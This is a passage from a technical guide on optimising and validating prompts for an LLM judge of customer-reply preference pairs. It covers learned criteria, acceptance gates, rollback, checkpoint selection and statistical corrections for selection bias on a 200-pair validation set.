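Li and colleagues took 500 training pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, and GPT-4o disagreed with the labels on 92 of them. For each mistake, GPT-4o proposed a new criterion with a scoring guide and tried it on the same pair, with up to ten attempts to get the right answer. This produced 88 criteria. The researchers dropped those that gave the two responses similar scores, which left 40, and kept the 16 that corrected the most mistakes.

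Each new pair of responses then gets 16 votes, one for each criterion. These votes overrule the judge only if the totals for the two responses differ by more than a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 4 using another 200 pairs. A vote of 11 to 5 therefore overrules the judge, but a vote of 10 to 6 does not.

On a separate test set of 1,000 pairs, the method raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 83.6% to 86.2%, though the detailed results list the starting figure as 83.0%. A majority vote over 16 judgements using fixed criteria reached 84.5%, so the learned criteria scored only 1.7 points higher than repeated judging.

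The gain was also uneven. Agreement rose from 81.5% to 91.0% on pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to expose judges' biases, but fell from 92.7% to 90.0% on safety-related pairs from WildGuard. On HelpSteer2 it rose only from 71.7% to 72.2%, while the fixed-criteria vote reached 75.9%. The shop's pairs are probably more like HelpSteer2's, which contain ordinary responses, than OffsetBias's.

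The threshold for overruling the judge turned out to be important. Li and colleagues applied the 16 criteria unchanged to parts of RewardBench, leaving out mathematics and code. Agreement was 87.2% for the original judge, 86.8% when the panel always decided, and 90.5% when the panel needed a clear majority to overrule the judge. The method requires 17 judgements per pair instead of one.

### Optimising a judge of images

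Revision is harder when the judge assesses images, because the model revising the prompt has to look at many of the judge's mistakes at once, and models reason poorly over more than about five to ten images. Replacing the images with ordinary captions doesn't help, because captions can omit the details that affected people's ratings. For example, the caption "A woman holding a cup" leaves out the sixth finger that made people rate the image as unnatural.

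Pan and colleagues therefore optimise two prompts, an approach they call bi-level prompt optimisation (BLPO). The judge prompt p tells the judge how to assess the image itself. The description prompt q tells another model how to describe the judge's mistakes in words for the model that revises p. BLPO scores a description prompt by how much the resulting revision helps:

score(q; p) = loss with the current prompt p − loss with the revised prompt p′

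In each round, an inner loop tries several description prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. The outer loop then uses that description prompt to revise the judge prompt. A description prompt that asks about hands, shadows and lettering should lead to a better revision than one that asks for a general summary.

The experiments used GPT-o3 to revise the prompts and three open-weight models as judges. Each of the four human-labelled datasets had 100 to 200 images for optimisation and the same number for testing. The biggest gain was in judging whether images were safe, where Llama 4 Maverick's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each category equally, rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The next-best optimiser reached 0.72. The same judge's score for checking whether an image matched its caption rose from 0.75 to 0.80, which another optimiser, TextGrad, also reached. Its score for rating naturalness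 on a seven-point scale rose from 0.26 to 0.33, which is still poor.

Learning the description prompt accounted for part of the benefit. When Llama 4 Scout judged safety, macro F1 was 0.73 with a fixed prompt asking for a detailed description and 0.81 with a learned prompt. Almost every run stopped improving within five rounds.

### When a plain rubric did better

RAND's 2026 comparison of grading methods was much less favourable to prompt optimisation. It tested five methods on four expert-graded benchmarks: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology and a set of logs from AI agents trying to order DNA.

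The simplest method gave the judge a single prompt with the task, a rubric and a description of each score. In metaprompting, a language model expanded that rubric with more detailed rules and examples. The list-of-items method judged each required item in a separate call and added up the results. Criteria decomposition split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The fifth method used DSPy, a library for building and optimising prompts, with MIPROv2 as the optimiser and mean absolute error as the objective.

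The table shows RAND's results averaged over its five judge models. The figures are mean absolute errors, rescaled so that benchmarks with different scoring scales are comparable, and lower is better.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
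| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | not tested | not tested |
| DSPy optimisation | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three benchmarks. On the biology answers, the list of items did better because it helped the weaker judges. DSPy had a higher error than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku on biology, where DSPy's error was lower by only 0.012.

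However, the optimiser learned from synthetic labels rather than the experts' grades, because RAND wanted to save scarce human labels. GPT-4.1 wrote responses intended to earn a particular score, o4-mini graded them, and the program kept those whose grade matched the intended score and whose text wasn't too similar to an existing response. A person then reviewed the results and corrected any grades that seemed wrong. DSPy chose the prompt that best reproduced these labels, and RAND tested it on real responses with expert grades. A prompt can do well on the synthetic labels by fitting the way GPT-4.1 imitates a mediocre essay, which is little help in grading real students' essays.

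A more basic fault is that the optimised essay prompt RAND prints tells the judge to score essays from 1 to 4, although the experts graded them from 1 to 6. The judge therefore can't give any essay a 5 or a 6. The four examples in the prompt all have scores of 3 or 4, so the synthetic set may have contained few top essays. Comparing the prompt with the original rubric would have revealed the mistake, and freezing the scoring scale would have prevented it.

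The results for the DNA-ordering logs also look odd, because four of the five judges had exactly the same average error with DSPy, 0.188, and the same standard error when RAND compared them with a baseline judge. The optimised prompts probably led all four to give nearly identical scores, perhaps by pushing them towards one fixed score. Giving every attempt a similar score can keep the mean error fairly low without distinguishing good attempts from bad ones.

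The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 and early 2025. RAND left out models that reason at length before answering. Newer judges may follow long prompts better or need less help from them, so these differences would probably not be the same size with them.

The single rubric also had the advantage of being essentially the one the experts had used, so the judge already had the criteria behind the grades and an optimiser had little to add. The starting prompts in the more favourable studies were much less detailed. For the safety task, Pan and colleagues started with a one-sentence question about whether an image was safe or unsafe. Their optimised prompt for naturalness describes what each score from 1 to 7 means, which a careful person would have included from the start. Much of the gain in such studies may come from simply having a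 proper rubric.

RAND's results therefore don't show that optimisation on human labels fails. Wen et al., Pan et al. and Li et al. all found improvements on separate test data when they used real preference labels or ratings. RAND's advice to start with a single clear rubric still holds, as does its warning that extra detail and structure can make a judge worse. The shop's preference pairs may well reflect standards that staff have never written down, so an optimiser could find something useful in them. But the team should first write the best single rubric it can, and replace it only with a version that does better on pairs its own staff have labelled.

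## Accepting, rejecting and rolling back versions

An optimiser may write dozens of versions of the shop's judge prompt, and some will be worse than the versions they came from. The team can guard against this in three ways. All three compare validation scores, so they are easy to confuse, but they act at different times.

- An acceptance gate acts before a version comes into use, by blocking a candidate that fails its test.
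- Best-checkpoint return acts at the end of a run. The program looks back over all the saved versions and returns the one with the highest validation score, which may not be the latest.
- Rollback acts on a version already in use, by putting an earlier one back in its place.

### A loop with all three

In the loop below, score(v) is the number of the 200 validation pairs on which version v agrees with staff. The shop uses the current version for its daily judging during the search.

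```
current = starting prompt
best = current
misses = 0

while misses < patience:
    candidate = revise(current)        # uses training pairs only
    save candidate and score(candidate)

    if score(candidate) >= score(current) - dip:
        current = candidate            # gate: accept

    if score(candidate) >= score(best) + min_gain:
        best = candidate
        misses = 0
    else:
        misses = misses + 1

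    if score(current) < score(best) - margin:
        current = best                 # rollback

return best                            # best-checkpoint return
```

Patience is the number of versions in a row that may fail to set a new best before the search stops. The minimum improvement, min_gain, prevents gains of one extra pair at a time from prolonging the search. The gate here is tolerant and accepts a candidate that scores slightly lower than the current version, by up to dip.

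Suppose the team sets patience to 2, min_gain to 2, dip to 3 and margin to 6, and the search produces these versions:

| Version | Agreements out of 200 | Gate | Best so far | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | Starting prompt | Version 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 142 | Accepts | Version 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 140 | Accepts a dip of 2 | Version 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 147 | Accepts | Version 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 144 | Accepts a dip of 3 | Version 4 | 1 |
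| 6 | 143 | Accepts a dip of 1 | Version 4 | 2, so the search stops |

When the search stops, version 6 is in use and agrees with staff on 143 pairs. The last line of the loop restores version 4, which agrees on 147. With a patience of 1, the search would have stopped at version 3 and returned version 2, which agrees on 142. None of these gaps is large enough to prove that one version is better than another on new messages, and the loop doesn't include a statistical test for this.

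Rollback never happened in this run, but it would have if the team had set patience to 4 and version 7 had scored 140. The gate would have accepted version 7, because it scored only 3 below version 6. Versions 5, 6 and 7 would each have passed the gate, but together they would have lost 7 pairs. Because that left version 7 more than 6 below the best score, the program would have restored version 4 and started the next revision from there.

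### When a strict gate makes rollback unnecessary

A strict gate accepts a candidate only if it beats the current version. If the team used the new-best test as its gate, the program would reject versions 3, 5 and 6. The current version would then always be the best so far, so rollback and best-checkpoint return would have no effect.

A strict gate limits the search. It would have blocked version 3, and version 4 was a revision of version 3, so the search might never have produced version 4.

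A strict gate only removes the need for the other two safeguards if every change passes through it and the validation scores stay fixed. GEPA doesn't work this way. Its minibatch check also lets weaker candidates into the pool, so the search has to choose the best version at the end. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) traces a GEPA search for a prompt to solve mathematics problems. The starting prompt had a validation score of 0.859, and the three candidates that entered the pool scored 0.868, 0.919 and 0.912. GEPA kept the last one available for revision because it did better on some problems, but returned the one that scored 0.919.

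Developers also need to choose the best checkpoint when they train a model's weights. Training makes many small updates, and testing the model on the whole validation set after each one would take too much compute. Developers therefore accept the updates without running this test each time, save checkpoints at intervals and choose the best one later.

New data can make rollback necessary even after a strict search. Suppose version 4 replaces version 2 in March, and in April the shop extends its return period. Staff label 100 new pairs. Version 4 agrees with them on 66 and version 2 on 74, because one of the rules added in version 4 states the old period, which was still correct in March. The team should restore version 2 for now, and may also decide to reopen the search. It has to compare both versions on the same new pairs, because a drop from version 4's 73.5% on the old pairs to 66% on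 the new ones could come from either the judge or a different mix of messages.

### Gates that check the score

Most published gates belong to systems that improve instructions for AI agents, but the same rules work for judge prompts. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) applies a strict gate to skills, which are instruction documents that an agent reads before starting a task. A language model proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements, and the program accepts the edited document only if it scores higher than the current one on held-out tasks. SkillOpt stores the current and best versions separately, although under this rule they are always the same.

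SkillOpt also records each rejected edit: what it changed, how far the score fell and which failures it was meant to fix. The optimiser receives this list when it writes its next proposals, and the list resets with each pass through the training tasks. In the shop's case, an entry might show that the judge got 7 fewer validation pairs right after "prefer the shorter reply" was added, so the optimiser wouldn't propose it again. The list passes a little information about the validation pairs to the optimiser, which is one more reason to keep a separate test set.

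The gate accepted only one to four edits for each finished document in Yang and colleagues' case studies. With GPT-5.5, these documents raised the average score on six benchmarks by 23.5 points compared with using no document.

The strict gate accepted harmful edits when Giummarra and colleagues ran SkillOpt on two models they hosted themselves. The task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several paragraphs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gate accepted one edit out of 20. That edit gained 0.8 points on the 100 questions used for selection, but the finished document scored 6.2 points below the plain prompt on 500 test questions. The edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers, and the longer answers matched the expected ones less closely.

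With Qwen3.8-27B, the edit raised the score by 15.6 points on the selection questions but lowered it by 3.2 on the test questions. A minimum improvement of one point would have blocked the DeepSeek edit but not this one. Qwen started at 62.0 on the selection questions, while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the test questions. A random split rarely produces such a large gap, so the selection and test runs probably differed in more than their questions. A gate should run each candidate exactly as the team will use it, with the same model, settings and output format.

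### Gates that also check what changed

A total score doesn't show how many verdicts an edit has changed. Suppose the current judge prompt agrees with staff on 142 pairs, and two candidates each agree on 147. One fixes 6 mistakes and makes 1 new one, while the other fixes 14 and makes 9. A strict gate treats them as equal. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBoost*, add a limit on the damage. For M cases, they define

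- Fix = (cases that were wrong and are now right) / M
- Regress = (cases that were right and are now wrong) / M

and accept a candidate only if Fix − Regress > 0 and Regress < ε. With ε set to 3%, or 6 pairs out of 200, the gate would accept the candidate that makes 1 new mistake and reject the one that makes 9. This seems sensible for a judge, because an edit that overturns 23 verdicts to gain 5 has probably altered much more than it was meant to. Its gain is also more likely to be luck.

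Lin and colleagues generate several candidates, some cautious and some bolder, from the same diagnosis of what went wrong. Of the candidates that pass their acceptance test, they take the one with the largest gain. But the test uses the same cases that produced the diagnosis, so the shop should count fixes and new mistakes on its validation pairs instead.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, use a gate on rubrics themselves. Their rubrics tell a judge how to assess an agent's use of skills: whether it chose the right documents, followed the key steps, did them in the right order and checked the result. In each round, a model proposes a small change to a rubric after seeing how the judge applied it to ten recorded runs of the agent. The program then compares the old and new rubrics on up to five other runs, which that model hasn't seen. It accepts the change only if it meets four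 conditions:

1. It does no worse on a set of basic requirements. For example, the judge must not give credit for a step when the record contains no evidence of it.
2. It raises an overall quality score by more than 0.2. This score covers matters such as how well the judge supports its verdicts with evidence, and how compact the rubric is.
3. At least one concrete measure improves, such as the share of key steps with evidence. Greater confidence on the judge's part doesn't count.
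4. It leaves the protected parts alone. It may not edit the list of key steps, change the weights, delete a whole area of assessment or alter the separate test of whether the agent completed the task.

The process stops after three rejections in a row, after six rounds, or when the model proposes no usable change. It then returns the accepted version with the best validation score, or the original if none scored higher.

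A gain on five validation cases could easily be chance, so the limits on what a change may touch probably provide much of the protection. The shop can get the same protection by freezing parts of its judge prompt, and it has 200 validation pairs instead of five.

Zhu and colleagues report 94 rounds over 28 tasks, with a minimum of three and a maximum of six per task. At least 20 tasks must therefore have ended after exactly three rounds, the earliest point at which three rejections can stop the process. Many of them probably kept their original rubric. The final rubrics still did better on average when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared them with human-written references. They covered 83.7% of the points in those references, up from 71.6%, and decisions based on them to keep or discard a run matched the human decisions in 96% of cases, up from 82%.

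### A threshold for rollback

*Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a rollback rule for a different kind of system, the long-term memory of a personal assistant. An automatic search adjusts how the assistant extracts, stores and retrieves information. If the best candidate in a round doesn't improve accuracy enough, the search keeps the current settings and becomes less likely to change the same setting again. To protect against slow decline, a separate rule restores the best accepted version whenever current accuracy is more than 3 percentage points below that version's, even if the search has just accepted a candidate.

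The shop's loop uses the same rule, since its margin of 6 pairs is 3% of 200. A smaller margin would roll the search back after almost every dip, and a larger one would leave a poor judge in use for longer.

The evidence for this rule is thin. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the whole search raised accuracy from 75.6% to 94.7%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of rollback. *Mi-Memory* tested the search only offline, where every question has a known answer. A live judge has no accuracy score until staff label some of its recent cases.

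### What a gate can guarantee

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about strict gates for accepting new evaluators. Its system searches for better AI agents and better evaluators at the same time. One evaluator grades all the agents for a fixed period, and then a challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on a labelled validation set. In the basic version, this set never changes.

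Let Q(e) be the share of N validation cases that evaluator e judges correctly. Suppose the program always picks the evaluator with the highest Q from a group that includes the current one, and keeps the current one if there is a tie. Then Q rises with every replacement, and there can be at most N replacements.

*Proof.* The current evaluator is in the group and wins ties, so only a challenger with a higher Q can replace it. Q rises by at least 1/N with each replacement and can't exceed 1, so there can be at most N replacements.

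The shop's starting prompt agrees with staff on 136 of 200 pairs, so a strict search could replace it at most 64 times.

This guarantee covers only the validation score, not performance on new cases, and it does not require good labels. It would hold even if the team had chosen the labels by tossing a coin, and each prompt that a strict gate accepted would then match the coin tosses better than the last. A prompt that contained all 200 answers could reach a Q of 1 without being any better at judging new replies.

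The proof also requires the exact value of each Q. If the program has only estimates, each within η of the true value, the evaluator it chooses can be worse than the current one by up to 2η. Suppose η is 2 points. A current judge with a true score of 73 might get an estimate of 71, while a challenger with a true score of 69.5 gets 71.4 and replaces it. If the program makes new estimates for each comparison, these losses can add up, so rollback can be useful even with a strict gate.

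To guard against lucky estimates, Iacob and colleagues rank evaluators by a cautious lower estimate of their scores that accounts for how many cases each one has judged. In one experiment, they used the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for the true score. By that measure, a judge that is right on 147 of 200 cases scores about 0.68, while one that is right on 8 of 10 scores only 0.53. The second judge therefore couldn't replace the first, despite its higher raw accuracy.

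One of their experiments shows that a better validation score can bring little improvement in use. While their system searched for better programming agents, a series of code reviewers judged the agents' work, and tests showed which code worked. The first five replacement reviewers had validation scores of about 0.2 and accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing code. The sixth scored 0.36 but accepted 92% of the working code and 92% of the failing code, so its verdicts were useless. Only the last reviewer, which scored 0.48, distinguished working code from failing code to any extent. It accepted 21% of the failing code, but only 35% of the working code. The gate correctly accepted each replacement because the validation score rose, but several replacements brought little or no benefit to the search.

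If the provider updates the judge model, the same prompt may produce different verdicts, so restoring an old prompt won't restore the old judge. For each checkpoint, the team should store the model's exact version and settings, along with the verdicts it produced on every validation pair. If the old model is no longer available, the team has to score the old prompts again before choosing one.

### Choosing a checkpoint for a trained judge

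When a judge's training reward comes from another model, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy alone can yield a bad one. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges without human labels in the reward. The judge assesses a response against a list of criteria, explaining its reasoning and giving a yes or no for each. A copy of the same model, called the checker, reads that reasoning and gives it a score from 0 to 4, which serves as the reward. The checker changes whenever the judge does, so training can damage the checker that supplies the reward.

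To detect this, Liu and colleagues kept 100 prompts with human-verified answers, which they used only to choose a checkpoint. Every ten training steps, they calculated

V = (A + 2F) / 3

Here A is the judge's accuracy on the individual criteria. F is the checker's fidelity, 1 − e, where e is the average gap between the checker's score and the human-verified score, divided by 4. The program saves a checkpoint whenever V reaches a new high and returns the last one saved. Training continues from the latest weights regardless of V, so there is no gate.

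Fidelity counts double because training compares several attempts at the same prompt, and so depends on the differences between their checker scores. Suppose two attempts deserve 3 and 2, but the checker gives them 2 and 3. Each score is wrong by 1, but the difference is wrong by 2, and training rewards the worse attempt. The average error in a difference can be up to twice the average error in a single score. This is a reason to give fidelity extra weight, but it doesn't prove that 2 is the right weight. The exact value mattered little, since any weight from about 1.6 to 11 pointed to the same part of the training run.

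For Qwen3.5-9B, the index selected step 130 of 200. By then, the judge's accuracy on the validation criteria had risen from 60.8% to 73.7%. It kept rising afterwards, so selecting on accuracy alone would have led to step 180. Liu and colleagues compared the two checkpoints on four other benchmarks. Averaged across the benchmarks, step 130 scored 1.20 points below the best checkpoint for each, and step 180 scored 5.41 points below. Step 130 beat the untrained model on all four benchmarks, while step 180 did so on only two.

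The final checkpoint, step 200, fell 5.51 points short, about as bad as step 180. Compared with step 130, its accuracy on medical conversations fell from 85.9% to 82.9%, and its correlation with human ratings of summaries fell from 0.441 to 0.345. The drop in correlation accounts for more than half of the difference between the two checkpoints. By this stage the checker had become lenient, giving mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4, so the reward no longer separated good attempts from bad ones.

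For Gemma-4-E4B-it, the other model in the comparison, the index and accuracy alone both selected step 160. The Qwen result may also be partly due to the validation set, which contained only difficult criteria. On a second set of 100 prompts with the full range of criteria, accuracy peaked at 95.3% at step 130 and fell to 89.7% by the end of training. Accuracy on a more representative validation set would therefore have selected the same checkpoint as the index, without any measure of the checker, although the labels for the second set came from a panel of language models, not people.

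## Estimating how much the validation score overstates quality

Version 4 of the shop's judge prompt scored highest in the search, agreeing with staff on 147 of the 200 validation pairs (73.5%). Because of selection bias, it will probably agree with them less often on new replies. The size of the drop depends on the number of validation pairs, the number of prompts the team compared, and what the optimiser learned from earlier scores.

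### The best of 20 scores

Suppose a prompt would agree with staff on 70% of all the shop's messages. Its score on n random pairs has a standard error, or typical distance from the true rate, of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For 200 pairs that is 3.2 percentage points, so a score of 67% or 73% would not be unusual.

Now suppose the optimiser writes 20 prompts, each with a true agreement of 70%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be 1.87 standard errors too high on average, which is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner then scores about 76%, but the 6-point gain is not real.

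In practice the errors are correlated, because every prompt judges the same 200 pairs. If those pairs happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, and this doesn't help any one prompt to win. Selection bias comes only from the part of the error that differs between prompts. If the errors have correlation ρ and e_k is the expected maximum of k normal draws, then

selection bias ≈ e_k · √(1 − ρ) · standard error

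If the correlation between prompts' correctness on the same pairs is 0.75, the bias halves to about 3 points. Two prompts that are each right 70% of the time would then disagree on about 21 of the 200 pairs, with one right and the other wrong.

| Prompts compared on 200 pairs | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in points, independent errors | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
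| Bias in points, correlation 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

Selection bias is largest when the candidate prompts are equally good. If one prompt is much better than the others, it will be selected despite noise in the validation scores, so its score has almost no selection bias.

### A guarantee for a fixed list of prompts

These figures are averages, and in any one search the bias could be larger. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, give the standard guarantee, known as a union bound. The probability that at least one of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

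2k · e^(−2ε²n)

For 20 prompts and 200 pairs, this probability is 5% when ε is 0.129, so the team can be 95% sure that none of the 20 scores is wrong by more than about 13 points. With 200 prompts, this margin rises to only 15 points because it depends on the logarithm of k, the number of prompts.

The bound is loose, partly because it adds up each prompt's chance of a large error as if no two prompts could have large errors at once, though prompts that give mostly the same verdicts often do. It is also loose because it must hold for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. A normal approximation for prompts with 70% agreement gives about 10 points for the same guarantee.

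A more serious problem is that the bound requires a list of prompts chosen without using the validation results, and an optimiser uses those results to write new prompts. It wrote version 5 by revising version 4, and would have written something else if version 4 had failed the gate. The bound therefore has to cover every prompt the search could have reached. If the optimiser receives only a pass or fail for each of 20 prompts, the search could have reached about a million prompts, and the guarantee weakens to 21 points. If it receives each exact score, which can take 201 values, the guarantee weakens to a useless 51 points.

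### Comparing two prompts on the same pairs

To compare a candidate with the current prompt, the team should count the pairs that only one of the two prompts judges correctly. Suppose the candidate fixes 18 of the current prompt's mistakes and makes 10 new ones. It then gets 8 more of the 200 pairs right, a gain of 4 percentage points. The other 172 pairs don't show which prompt is better.

If the prompts were equally good, each of the 28 changed pairs would be as likely to be a fix as a new mistake. Under that assumption, an exact sign test gives an 18.5% chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 (p = 0.185), so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. With 10 new mistakes, the candidate would need 23 fixes to bring p below 0.05.

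A candidate that fixes 8 mistakes and makes no new ones also gains 4 points, but its p-value is 0.008. This is another reason to use a gate that limits new mistakes.

For the candidate with 18 fixes, the standard error of the gain is 2.6 points. It would have been about 4.5 if the team had scored the two prompts on separate samples. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the same sample for both reduces the standard error whenever the prompts tend to be right on the same cases. The paper's optimiser, BudgetAPO, therefore scores every candidate on one fixed set. Drawing new cases at each step instead lowered the average test score from 71.6% to 70.2%.

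The sign test has the same weakness as the raw score if the team picked the candidate because it did best on those pairs. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies p by the number of candidates compared. If the candidate with 8 fixes was the best of 20, its corrected p is 0.16. The correction is cautious when the candidates are similar, and it doesn't fully account for an adaptive search.

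### Using one validation set many times

Every score an optimiser receives gives it some information about the validation labels. Blum and Hardt show how an attacker can use this information to inflate a validation score. In the shop's case, suppose 100 judges choose between replies by tossing a coin. The best of them would agree with staff on about 59% of the 200 validation pairs. The attacker keeps every judge that got at least half the pairs right and takes a majority vote among them. The vote would agree with staff on about 65% of the validation pairs but only 50% of new ones. An optimiser that merges parts of its highest-scoring prompts could inflate its score in a similar way by accident.

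One defence is to give the optimiser less information about the validation set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that makes a validation set reusable. The optimiser can see the training pairs but can query the validation pairs only through a separate program.

1. The program calculates the prompt's score on both sets.
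2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the validation score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a prompt scores 74% in training and 72% in validation, the optimiser receives 74%, which shows only that the two scores are close. If a prompt scores 85% in training and 73% in validation, the optimiser receives a number near 73%, and this uses up one unit of the budget. The noise keeps any single pair from having much effect on the answers, so the optimiser can't fit its prompts to particular pairs. The same idea underlies differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record.

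According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a dataset of n cases can support grows exponentially with n if the questions are fixed in advance, but only in proportion to n in ordinary adaptive use. Thresholdout can answer exponentially many adaptive questions, as long as the number of those questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n².

These results describe rates of growth, and their guarantees can require enormous amounts of data. A team that wants answers within 10 points for 20 adaptively chosen prompts, with 95% confidence, needs over a million validation pairs under the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove for Thresholdout, even with a budget of 1. If the 20 prompts are fixed in advance, the union bound requires about 335 pairs. The shop could still use Thresholdout as a sensible precaution, but its set of 200 pairs is too small for the proof to apply.

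Blum and Hardt's own mechanism, the Ladder, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a prompt beats the best announced score by more than a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous announced score. With a margin of 2 points and a best announced score of 68%, the Ladder announces 70% for a prompt that scores 70.5%. If the next prompt scores 71.5%, it announces 70% again, as it would for a prompt that scored 50%.

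The Ladder helps because the best score can rise only a limited number of times, which limits how many prompts the search could have reached. For example, if the shop's optimiser receives only a pass or fail for each prompt, and the search ends after four acceptances or 20 prompts, it could have reached 6,195 prompts instead of a million. The union bound then gives 18 points. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard gains in proportion to the square root of that number. For the shop's 20 prompts and 200 pairs, however, their general formula gives an error of more than 50 points whatever the margin.

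Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference. The candidate with 18 fixes and 10 new mistakes would pass, since its gain of 4 points exceeds the margin of 2.6. They call this test mainly a heuristic, because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

The guarantee also weakens if one person enters with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Running an optimiser five separate times on the same validation pairs and picking the best result is like entering with five accounts.

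Ordinary use may do much less harm than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition on photo quality and got almost the same rankings as the organisers, because the teams had hardly overfitted. They suggest that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their previous best are, in effect, already using the Ladder. But that competition computed its public scores from 3,600 labels, 18 times as many as the shop has for validation.

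### How far validation gains carry over

Most studies of this overstatement use prompts that perform a task, so they are only a rough guide to judge prompts. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the average gain of 17 prompts fell from 7.9 points in validation to 5.2 on the test. The tasks covered law, general knowledge, following instructions, mathematics and privacy, with at most 32 questions in each validation set and 66 in each test set. Of the 12 prompts that improved in validation, nine also improved on the test, and the other three each answered one fewer question correctly.

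Selection bias can explain only part of that gap, because in eight of the 17 runs the program returned the last version it wrote rather than the one with the best score. The optimiser's access to the validation questions and answers may matter more. Accuracy on test questions was 95.3% when the researchers deliberately gave those questions to the optimiser as feedback, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

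*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) is the closest study to the shop's problem. It optimised the prompts of a judge made up of three GPT-5.5 agents that debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Two optimised versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right (66.7%). On 120 held-out examples, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, while the original prompts scored 53.3%.

With 24 examples, a score has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the tie was almost no evidence that the versions were equally good. The difference on the larger set looks real. The better version was right on every example that any alternative got right, so it beat the other on ten examples and lost on none.

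Its advantage over the original prompts is less certain. It fixed seven examples and broke none, which gives a p of 0.0156, but Ji had tested seven alternatives, and the Bonferroni correction raises p to about 0.11. Rerunning the original prompts changed their score by about 3.3 points, compared with a measured gain of 5.8. A second set of 120 examples showed a gain of 5.0 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Running the shop's current prompt twice on the same pairs would show how many verdicts change between runs.

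The amount by which the validation score overstates quality can vary between runs of the same search. When Lumer and colleagues optimised a research agent, they ran the search three times, each time choosing a prompt on 24 tasks and checking it on 500.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
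| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

Every prompt improved on the test tasks, but the run with the smallest validation gain came second on the test. The spread of results on the test tasks suggests that a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. Choosing the best of several prompts on so few tasks would therefore be expected to produce gaps of this size between validation and test results. A team can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later validation score.

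BudgetAPO chose its prompts on even smaller sets, usually of 10 to 25 cases. Liu and colleagues took between 9 and 13 prompts from each of 35 searches and scored them on 40 test cases. The median rank correlation between selection scores and test scores was only 0.20, and in more than a third of the searches it was zero or negative. The true correlation is probably stronger, because scores on 40 cases are noisy and most of these prompts were already the best of their search. Selecting on so few cases ranked good prompts poorly, but it still helped, as the chosen prompt beat the average of its group by a median of 1.7 points.

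### Reducing the gap

The most reliable remedy is to label new pairs and test a few finalists on them. If the shop's team compares its best three prompts on 300 new pairs, the selection bias falls from about 3 points to about 1, assuming a correlation of 0.75. If it compares only one finalist with the current prompt, there is no selection bias. Labeling the 300 pairs would take staff about five hours. The new pairs have to be real cases, unlike RAND's synthetic ones, and they still can't reveal faults in the staff's own labels.

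No method of reporting scores can replace this extra data. Blum and Hardt prove that even for k prompts fixed in advance, the worst-case error of any method using n validation examples is at least a constant times √(log k / n).

Shorter prompts have less room for details of particular examples. When Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers from their winning prompt, it kept 0.047 of its 0.083 gain on 100 test tasks. The 0.036 drop could easily be due to chance. A team can run this check on any optimised judge prompt by deleting the parts that look specific to training cases and comparing the two versions on the same pairs.

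Targeting length alone is crude because a rule's length doesn't determine how narrow it is. TextReg, from Fu and colleagues, discourages both length and narrowness during the search.

- Before each rewrite, a language model sorts the proposed corrections into general rules, patches for particular cases, and matters of style. It keeps only the general rules, and is readier to accept a rule that has come up repeatedly.
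- After the rewrite, the program measures how much the prompt has grown, and a language model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
- If either has happened, the next rewrite comes with an instruction to shorten or generalise the prompt, but corrections that the task needs take priority.

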